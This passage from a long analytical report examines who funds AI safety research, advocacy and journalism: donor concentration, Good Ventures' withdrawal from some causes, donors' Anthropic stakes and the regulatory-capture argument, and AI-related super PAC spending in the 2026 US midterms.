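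In 2024 money was easy to find. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's pay for that person took about one hour. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's funding fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year and by May had about $150,000 in the bank. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned it down. Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, had also turned it down. Soon afterwards its *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the center was closing "due to a lack of funding".

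Eight refusals don't look like one donor's veto, but they may not be eight separate judgements. None of the eight funders gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of the work. Some told him that other groups looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed effective, and some had heard from third parties that the center wasn't a good use of money. The refusals would be strong evidence that the center was weak if each funder had studied it independently. But if several had talked to the same few people in Washington, the refusals might reflect only one or two opinions. Green-Lowe's account fits the second possibility fairly well, though he was appealing for donations and so isn't a neutral witness.

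A donor might also have hesitated for ordinary reasons. Much of the founding team quit soon after the first professional hires, and Green-Lowe had never formally led an organisation before. Open Philanthropy told him by email that it set a very high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because tax rules make money for them scarce. It praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. These are reasonable grounds, and none of them suggests that the center lost out because it asked too much of AI companies.

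In the comments under his post, a government relations specialist suggested another cause, which was that press coverage such as Politico's had tied advocacy groups to their donors and made it riskier for a prominent donor to support federal policy work. The commenter didn't know whether this had affected the center. If it did, that would be an unfortunate result of the reporting on donor influence, since a 501(c)(4) that names the law it wants is much more open than a fellowship or a discretionary gift. A second commenter suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow the industry down, but wasn't confident that this applied here and pointed out that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the center anyway.

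Very little was written down about either the half-hour calls of 2024 or the unexplained refusals of 2025. Good Ventures' peers in older parts of philanthropy often score proposals against published criteria. Such criteria would not have won funding for a weak applicant, but they would have told Green-Lowe, before he hired ten people, what he had to show. They would also let outsiders see whether advocacy groups face a higher bar than research groups.

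### Good Ventures drops some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. It said the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

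If the foundation was giving about $600 million a year, 5 percent is $30 million. That is a small amount for Moskovitz and Tuna, but it can be most of the budget for a group that works only on what it funds. According to a post in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had paid for much of one Rethink Priorities team's work over the previous 18 months. The author also believed, more tentatively, that the organisation had lost significant funding because of the change for research on digital sentience, the question of whether software could have experiences that matter morally.

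*An update from Good Ventures* acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on that last subject, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. The donor has the final say, so a cause that impresses the specialists on staff can still get nothing if the donor would rather not be associated with it or spend time on it. Everyone who works in the field then has to guess at the donor's preferences as well as the specialists'.

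Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping. One reader compiled a partial list in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, naming wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds and some gene editing. Good Ventures could easily have published the list, which would have shown other donors where the new funding gaps were.

Still, these causes survived the withdrawal. Good Ventures had said it hoped that other donors would step in and that the result would be "healthier and more resilient ecosystems", and some donors did step in. Wild Animal Initiative announced within months that its funding gap was being filled, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reports. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. Macroscopic now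 lists AI welfare among its priorities, and Longview has run a private fund for digital minds. Replacement donors can be unreliable too. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the bulletin's compiler found no sign that it had followed through.

Coefficient has wanted more donors to join it for several years. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that the organisation had long wanted to work with other donors and had begun to do so at scale. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* explains that new donors could back organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. In that piece, Open Philanthropy estimated that what it recommends to outside donors is typically two to five times as cost-effective as the grants Good Ventures would fund next. If the estimate is right, good projects were going without money because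 the largest donor couldn't or wouldn't pay for them and there were too few others.

### Journalism

The same donors pay for some of the reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms, and Coefficient gave it more than $1 million in 2025. Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

As with Horizon's fellows, the host directs the work and the donor affects how many people do it. But reporters, unlike congressional offices, are the people most likely to investigate a donor, and in a small field they may expect to need its money later. Transformer handles this fairly well by disclosing the tie in its articles. When a fellow works at a general newspaper, readers learn who pays only if the newspaper prints it.

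Other media grants give editors less discretion. The Future of Life Institute runs a Digital Media Accelerator for people who make videos and other content about AI safety. It says it is prioritising work on the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control of them. This is closer to paying for a message, and viewers should treat the content as they would any advocacy.

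### Money from AI company employees

The biggest change ahead may come from employees of the AI companies. As the companies sell shares to the public, some of their staff will become very rich, and many of them care about safety. Transformer has reported that Anthropic employees say they will give away billions. But pledges may not become grants, and the shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells.

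In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that this money will make the field less concentrated. Only a handful of groups in Washington have the lobbying arms, super PACs and congressional contacts to use large political gifts. He expects new donors either to give heavily to those few or to hold back, and thinks that too much money going to too few groups could provoke a backlash. His main example is a draft federal AI bill that would have strengthened safety rules while overriding many state laws. Established safety groups fought it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht liked the draft and acknowledges that bias. But even someone who opposed the bill could accept that a politician defending this compromise would have found few safety groups willing to help.

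Suppose the employees gave $1 billion a year (an invented figure) on top of the giving projected in the table for 2026. If a hundred of them gave equal amounts and each chose their own grants, the concentration index would fall from about 3,300 to about 1,400, below the merger threshold. If they all let Coefficient choose for them, it would rise to about 5,100. Concentration therefore depends more on how many people choose the grants than on how many rich people give. New donors with full-time jobs will want advice, and the firms best placed to offer it are already in the table. Coefficient appointed a head of philanthropic advice in October 2026 to expand its advisory service, and Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year.

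The money may also tie the field to the companies it wants governments to regulate. A donor who works at an AI company and still holds most of her shares loses money if a strict law hurts her employer, and she will probably hear its side of any argument first. But she may know more about the dangers than anyone in Washington, and some employees want stricter rules than their employers support. The OpenAI Foundation already poses this problem on a larger scale. Its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, an OpenAI co-founder runs its AI resilience programme, and by 1 November 2026 it hadn't published the list of grants it said in June it was finalising.

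Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says it has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It still expects to move about $100 million this year, so a funder can refuse this money and grow. A less strict rule would accept gifts only from people who had sold all their shares in those companies. That would remove donors' financial stake but not their friendships at the companies, and the funder would need to ask each donor for proof of the sale.

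## Do the donors profit from the rules their grantees propose?

In 2023 some critics of the AI safety network went beyond complaints about influence and suggested that its donors stood to make money from the laws their grantees wanted. Tim Stretton of POGO objected to fellows drafting laws from which their backers could gain, and Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian supplied the economics. The argument runs like this:

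1. The donors own parts of leading AI companies.
2. The people they fund want the government to license advanced AI, or something close to it.
3. Licensing protects leading companies from competitors.
4. So the donors gain when their grantees succeed.

Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, but they were a small part of his wealth, and he gave them to a nonprofit in 2025. The charge of profiting from the rules better fits Jaan Tallinn, who also has a stake in Anthropic, but several of the rules he favours would probably cost the company money.

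### What the donors own

The financial link to OpenAI is weak. Open Philanthropy's $30 million in 2017 was a grant that bought no shares, and Forbes India reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of the company. The grant did bring some influence, because Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board and kept it until 2021. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, but this gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI.

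Anthropic is different because Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021 and became a non-voting observer on its board. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy, but Politico and Forbes India both describe the investment as his own. They are probably right, since he promised Politico in 2023 that he would put any returns into philanthropy, which would hardly have been necessary if a charity already owned the shares.

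Forbes India estimated the Anthropic stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, about 2 percent of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures combined. Anthropic (2025) had announced a valuation of $183 billion that September, which would make the stake about 0.27 percent of the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first week worth $1.6 trillion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Without dilution, the stake would be worth $4.4 billion, but Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2025, so $3 billion to $4 billion is a better guess, or less if Forbes used a higher valuation than September's.

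The couple moved their shares into a nonprofit early in 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". But their spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell The New York Times which nonprofit, according to the extract in Matrice Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Without the name, outsiders can't find out who votes the shares, when the nonprofit plans to sell them or what the proceeds will pay for, which works against Tuna's stated aim.

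Another link, which has had less attention, is Divesh Makan, who sits on Good Ventures' three-member board and is a partner at ICONIQ, the firm that led Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. His firm gains if Anthropic prospers, and he helps govern the foundation that pays for much of the research and advocacy on how to regulate it. His influence on any particular grant is probably slight, because he has only one vote on the board and Coefficient's staff pick the grants. If ICONIQ also invests any of the couple's own money, they may still have a personal interest in Anthropic that the 2025 transfer didn't affect.

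The campaign for licensing took place in 2023, before the transfer. Moskovitz was then worth nearly $19 billion, and his Anthropic stake must have been well under $500 million, or less than 3 percent of his wealth. If a licensing law had raised Anthropic's value by a hypothetical 10 percent, he would have gained less than $50 million, which he had already said he would give away. His interest in AI policy also predates Anthropic. Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET two years before he invested in the company.

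Tallinn has much more at stake. He led the 2021 funding round, which valued Anthropic at about $461 million. The size of his stake is not public, and estimates vary enormously. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, following CNBC, suggests it could be worth tens of billions of dollars, depending on dilution and whether he has sold any shares. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. At the company's offer price, a $1 billion stake would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic, and a $20 billion stake would be about 1.3 percent.

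If the higher estimates are right, the same hypothetical 10 percent rise would bring Tallinn $2 billion, nearly sixty times what his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025. Neither Mint nor NDTV Profit mentions a transfer to charity like Moskovitz's. He also may not be able to sell soon. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes terms that restrict sales by holders of more than 0.5 percent for up to 365 days, so an AI law passed before November 2027 could affect his wealth directly. People familiar with the 2021 investment told CNBC that he had not expected it to make money, which may explain why he invested but doesn't reduce what he could gain or lose now.

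Sam Bankman-Fried, another early backer, has nothing left to gain, because the FTX estate sold his company's shares.

### The people in between

In October 2023, three people connected Open Philanthropy and its grantees to Anthropic's leadership. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

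Two of these ties ended when Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. Neither had much to gain financially while he served. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company, and the trust's five members must be "financially disinterested". The 2026 share prospectus includes the same condition, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But the trust elects four of the company's seven directors, so Matheny could help choose the company's board while he was president of a think tank and advising Congress on rules for that company. This was a conflict of duties, and leaving the trust was the right way to deal with it.

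Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy and went to work for Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, has 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, a count that includes his options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their household's stake in Anthropic is therefore several times as large as that of Moskovitz's nonprofit. In 2023, when Karnofsky was still setting strategy at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, Amodei was already an Anthropic co-founder with a large stake. Critics mostly wrote about Moskovitz's investment, but a conventional conflict-of-interest review would have started with this marriage. No published evidence shows that the marriage changed a grant.

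### Anthropic's co-founder opposed licensing

Several grantees wanted licensing. Jeff Alstott proposed it in a confidential plan, Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post, and Paul Scharre of CNAS argued for it. But in June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Altman was the chief executive urging Congress to adopt it.

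Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, whose co-founder Clark opposed licensing, and none in OpenAI, whose chief executive supported it. If he were using grants to raise the value of his shares, he would presumably have first asked what Anthropic wanted. This is evidence against the charge but doesn't refute it, because Clark's tweet was only one person's view, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record when Politico asked about its policy goals. A company can also benefit from a rule it opposes.

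### Who gains from a licence?

Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea famous, argued that established firms often welcome regulation because it can keep newcomers out. Raji made the same argument about AI, saying that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "entrenches them even further". Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies that have "vast resources" and so help start-ups, which build less dangerous systems and would be exempt.

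Raji and Levine were describing different laws. Suppose a licence costs every applicant $50 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, regardless of size. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the licence would cost it less than 0.1% of revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close or sell itself. Raji is right if every developer needs the licence, but if the law exempts everyone below a high threshold, Levine is right about the start-up because it pays nothing.

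Alstott's proposed threshold was above any existing model, so under his proposal Levine had the better case in 2023. But a threshold still protects the leaders from small companies that later want to build a frontier model, because those companies would have to pay for a licence out of much smaller revenue while trying to catch up. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone raises it.

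Clark's complaint about picking winners points to a problem beyond the expense of getting a licence. An official who can refuse licences can limit how many companies compete, which lets those already licensed charge more. The official would also have to get much of their technical advice from people at the licensed companies or at think tanks that depend on a few donors. Raji's worry about entrenchment is more justified the more discretion the official has, even if the threshold is high.

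The effect on a leading company therefore varies a lot by rule:

| Rule | Who pays | Likely effect on a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for every developer | Everyone, with small firms hit hardest | Helps it |
| Licence above a high computing threshold | The leaders, and anyone trying to join them | Costs it something, but shuts out some future rivals |
| Reports and outside tests above the threshold | The same firms, at much lower cost | Small either way |
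| Speed limit on all frontier developers | The leaders | Slows growth, but saves money and protects its lead |
| Limits on chip exports | Chipmakers and foreign developers | Helps it |

People may support a rule that would help a company for reasons other than profit. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competition. The bootleggers did profit, but that isn't evidence that the Baptists were insincere. Likewise, even if Altman supported licensing for commercial gain, Alstott could still have acted on principle.

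Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a researcher could watch how the price moves when Congress takes up a strict bill. A rise would suggest that investors expect the rule to protect the company. But one bill's effect would be hard to distinguish from other price swings unless it was very large. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), and about $1.6 trillion a day later. If both figures count shares the same way, the company lost nearly 9 percent of its value in a day, though no new law was imminent.

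### What the donors and Anthropic want now

The debate has moved from licences to the speed of AI development. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. A veto committee that blocked one of Anthropic's models could cost its shareholders, including Tallinn, a great deal of money. He also funded the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a government office with the power to block models.

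Anthropic's own position is more conditional. Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and promised at the opening bell to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but take other pacing measures only if its rivals did too. He also thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

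Insisting that all AI companies slow down together is reasonable if a company that slows alone loses customers to a less careful one, but it may also be profitable. When the US banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies no longer had to match one another's commercials, and several economists have concluded that their profits rose. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so a rule that let it spend less without falling behind could save it a lot of money. But investors who value the company at $1.6 trillion are counting on rapid growth, and a binding limit on the pace of development would disappoint them. Nobody can say yet which effect is larger.

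Chip export controls fit the charge of self-interest better than licensing does. Many effective altruists support the controls, and Amodei has done so publicly. They hamper Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic very little. Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act would also give American buyers first access to the best chips, and Anthropic is among the buyers that want the most. The donors' beliefs and a portfolio company's profits therefore coincide on this policy, which deserves more attention from critics. But the controls also appeal to national-security conservatives, so the coincidence proves little about the donors' motives.

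### The next donors will hold Anthropic shares

The claim that donors own parts of AI companies is becoming more accurate, even though Moskovitz has given up his shares. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price. That is more than five times Moskovitz's fortune and his foundation's assets combined. Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

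Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth. If the founders sent a tenth of the pledged money through Coefficient, it would have about $11 billion to recommend in grants, slightly more than Good Ventures held in late 2025. That budget would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price until the donors sold their shares.

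This incentive differs from the one critics described in 2023, when they feared that donors would support strict rules because of their shares. If strict rules would hurt Anthropic, a grantmaker hoping for its founders' money has a reason to go easy on the company. Donors' shares can't explain both strictness and leniency in every case, so anyone making either charge needs to specify the rule and whether it would raise or lower the share price.

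Coefficient could reduce the problem by asking donors to sell their shares before it advises them, or by putting a separate team with its own budget in charge of grants to Anthropic's critics. Waiting for donors to sell may be slow, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Coefficient's grants to groups campaigning against Anthropic stopped after the founders' money arrived, outsiders could see this in the grants database, as long as Coefficient lists those grants.

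### Interests other than money

Donors can want things from policy other than financial gain. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, and that strategic investments "can elevate attention" to safety. So he wanted influence, and a board observer's seat is a form of it. The 2025 transfer removed his financial gain from the shares but not his wish for influence, and it may have increased the money available to pursue that influence.

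Donors also have reputations to protect. Moskovitz and Tuna have told the public for years that AI could be catastrophic, and Tallinn has for longer. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, they will look foolish and will have spent a great deal of money that could have bought malaria nets. They will look far-sighted if governments adopt their views, whether or not the laws do any good. They would therefore have a reason to favour evidence of danger even if they had never bought a share.

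Conflict-of-interest rules handle this kind of interest badly, and it is unclear whether the Senate's rule on fellows covers it. Financial interests are easier to deal with because the owner can sell or disclose them. For example, Tallinn could publish the size of his stake, and Levine could name the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's.

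## How does this spending compare with the spending against AI regulation?

The big technology companies spend far more on lobbying than the groups that warn of AI catastrophe. But in the 2026 congressional elections, the network that wanted stricter AI rules probably spent slightly more than its main rival. Its largest known donor was Anthropic, so that contest was partly between AI companies.

### Lobbying in 2023 and 2024

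The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent close to $100,000 on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Meta reported about $19.3 million for the year, an average of $4.8 million per quarter, which is roughly 24 times what the two groups spent together. But a company reports one total for all its lobbying, and Meta also lobbied on privacy and children's safety. OpenAI, which had far fewer other issues to lobby on, reported $260,000 for all of 2023. The two safety groups together spent about 75% of that amount in the last quarter.

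OpenAI's lobbying spending then rose almost sevenfold, to $1.76 million in 2024. That May, Politico reported that industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand in Washington, where technology companies and investors were telling lawmakers that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown. Days later Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI legislation that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research. It left committees to consider when developers should have to test models before release, and it did not propose licensing. Three of the four had hosted Horizon fellows, so the plan counts against the view that the fellows had captured the agenda. But the lobbyists may not deserve much credit either, because Congress passes few technology laws in any case.

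The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money, and the companies' lobbyists stayed.

### Research money and the critics' donors

Most of the safety donors' money goes to research and training. Coefficient's $409 million of AI grants in 2025 was more than six times what the main pro-regulation network spent on the 2026 elections, but much of it paid for laboratory work, so the total can't be compared directly with Meta's spending on lobbying. Industry has no equivalent figure, because companies don't have to publish what they give to think tanks, and their own research budgets mostly pay for products.

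Researchers who stress the harm AI already does also have wealthy donors. In November 2023 ten foundations, including the Omidyar Network, Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on AI safety. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations led by MacArthur and Omidyar promised another $500 million over five years, under the name Humanity AI. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of Coefficient's AI grants for 2025, and the money also has to cover education, culture and work.

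Some critics of Open Philanthropy's influence have links to these donors. Deborah Raji has been a Mozilla fellow, and Data & Society started with a gift from Microsoft. Anyone who asks who pays Jeff Alstott should ask the same about these critics. Their funding is a little more secure than his, though, because a researcher who annoys one of ten foundations can still apply to the other nine.

Adding this money to industry's would be a mistake, because Raji and her colleagues mostly want more regulation. They want it to address discrimination, surveillance and privacy, and companies lobby against much of that too.

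### The 2026 election money

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. It works through a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action in response. This 501(c)(4) group, which is tied to three super PACs, supports stronger safeguards.

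| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
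| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The fundraising claims come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First Action's $80 million includes only $20 million from Anthropic, because the company made its second gift, also $20 million, in July.

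Announced totals are much larger than those in public filings. In February 2026 Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $125 million, while its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By 14 October its lead committee had received $75.98 million, according to federal records cited in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated groups that don't disclose donors. Another part is a second $25 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife backed out of giving after OpenAI employees protested.

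Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) attributes $50 million to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Together with the Brockmans' $25 million, that would make up about 99 percent of the lead committee's receipts. If the firm and its founders are counted as one donor, the concentration index is about 5,400, the same as for AI safety grants in 2025. The objection that one couple dominates the safety field therefore applies in much the same way to the field's best-known opponent.

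Adding up the committees' reported spending is also misleading. Leading the Future's lead committee passed $47 million to other committees and reported no election advertising of its own. If one of its affiliated committees then spends that money on television ads, a total that includes the transfers counts each dollar twice.

The most quoted total combines money from both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups with secret donors. The watchdog correctly counts Anthropic as part of the industry, but a reader could easily mistake the whole sum for spending against regulation. Its introduction doesn't give a breakdown, but three amounts add up to exactly $180 million: $75 million for Leading the Future, $40 million from Anthropic, and $65 million in two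 Meta committees, as listed in an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. If that is how the figure came about, more than a fifth of it came from Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, and more than a third was in the Meta committees, which the tracker described as dormant in June.

Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR that the rivalry between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). That is largely true of the donors, though some OpenAI staff gave to candidates who want stricter rules.

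### What employees gave directly to candidates

Employees of the AI companies can also give to a candidate's campaign, up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI's employees had given more than $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work on safety, while OpenAI's president was funding the side opposed to AI regulation.

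Anthropic's employees gave the most to Alex Bores ($186,000), a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, and to Scott Wiener (more than $110,000), who led the effort to pass California's. These sums are far smaller than a super PAC's, but each dollar is worth more because the candidate decides how to spend it and because broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest advertising rates close to an election. Super PACs aren't entitled to those rates.

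Anthropic says its employees give as private citizens. That is probably true of each donation, but together the donations made the company's staff an important source of money for two politicians who write AI laws. Employees also gave $2.15 million to Public First's super PAC in one quarter, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Federal filings name donors who give more than $200 to a campaign or super PAC, so anyone can look most of these people up.

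### Who gave the $5.5 million?

Public First Action has not disclosed who supplied at least $5.5 million of the money it passed to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* (April 2026). When the group gives to a super PAC, the filing names only the group. Anthropic was the only donor it had publicly acknowledged, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

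Anthropic's condition limits election spending less than it seems to. Its gift pays for public education that other donors might otherwise have had to fund, which frees their money for elections. The gift also raises the amount Public First Action can legally spend on campaigns. Politics can't be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), and lawyers usually take that to mean it must be less than half of spending. So each dollar Anthropic puts into education lets the group spend almost another dollar on campaigns.

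Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient, called the arrangement ironic. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and the super PACs' named donors come from a community that values openness highly.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Its spokesman said it was speaking up for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation "are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". He is right, but that is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than is customary. Transformer conceded that secrecy about a dangerous model and secrecy about a campaign donor do different kinds of harm, which is a better defence. A voter watching an advertisement would still want to know who paid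 for it. Public First Action could fix this without naming every supporter by asking donors whose money is meant for elections to give directly to the super PACs, as Cohen did.

Industry's groups do better on this test, at least for election advertising. Leading the Future named all its own donors. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs social media advertisements for a national AI law and hides its donors. So does Innovation Council Action, a group led by Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser. By April neither of those two groups had passed money to a super PAC, though Transformer expected Budowich's group to create one.

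Perplexity, an AI company, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI. Perplexity is not allowed to spend on elections itself because it is a government contractor.

It's harder to trace how Leading the Future spent its money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that American Mission and Think Big put $17.4 million and $21.3 million through two new Delaware companies, which paid for everything from advertising to consultants. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hides who did the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The commission didn't have enough members to rule on the complaint.

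### What the money bought in November

The networks' most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the district's next congressman, who had also campaigned on AI safety and says he favours much of what Bores did.

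Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to decide who won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says it was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, partly to punish candidates who favoured regulation. This time the punishment seems to have backfired. Safety advocates rallied, the Brockmans dropped their second gift, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

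Both networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

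Leading the Future's record of 41 winners from 48 candidates is less impressive than it looks, because many of them held safe seats. Public First's 10 winners from 17 is harder to interpret. It spent about $3.7 million per candidate, compared with about $1.1 million for Leading the Future, and several of its Republicans lost in a very good year for Democrats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in several states won by campaigning against data centres. That was happening with or without AI money, so neither network can claim much credit for it.

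The best evidence that Public First made a difference is a North Carolina primary that Valerie Foushee narrowly won after one of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. Her office had published the House Science Committee's 2023 letter that criticized the quality of AI safety research. She now promises to demand "accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI, which is consistent with both the letter and her backers' goals.

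Leading the Future can be less sure that the winning candidates it backed share its views on AI regulation. One of its top beneficiaries, Ben McAdams of Utah, wants "federal guardrails". Its network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Fairshake spent $166 million that year and Elon Musk more than $445 million, each more than the two networks' combined $117 million. White's tracker shows a lower total of $79 million for all the AI groups together, but it counts only super PAC spending on House and Senate seats. The $117 million appears to include state races such as Donalds's and possibly other costs.

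Even with equal spending, opponents of regulation have an advantage, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who won't veto it. Its opponents can stop it with 41 senators. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made this point after the election, when he advised supporters of regulation to seek "a broad coalition". His network has just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028.

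## What does a funding tie show about whether a risk claim is true?

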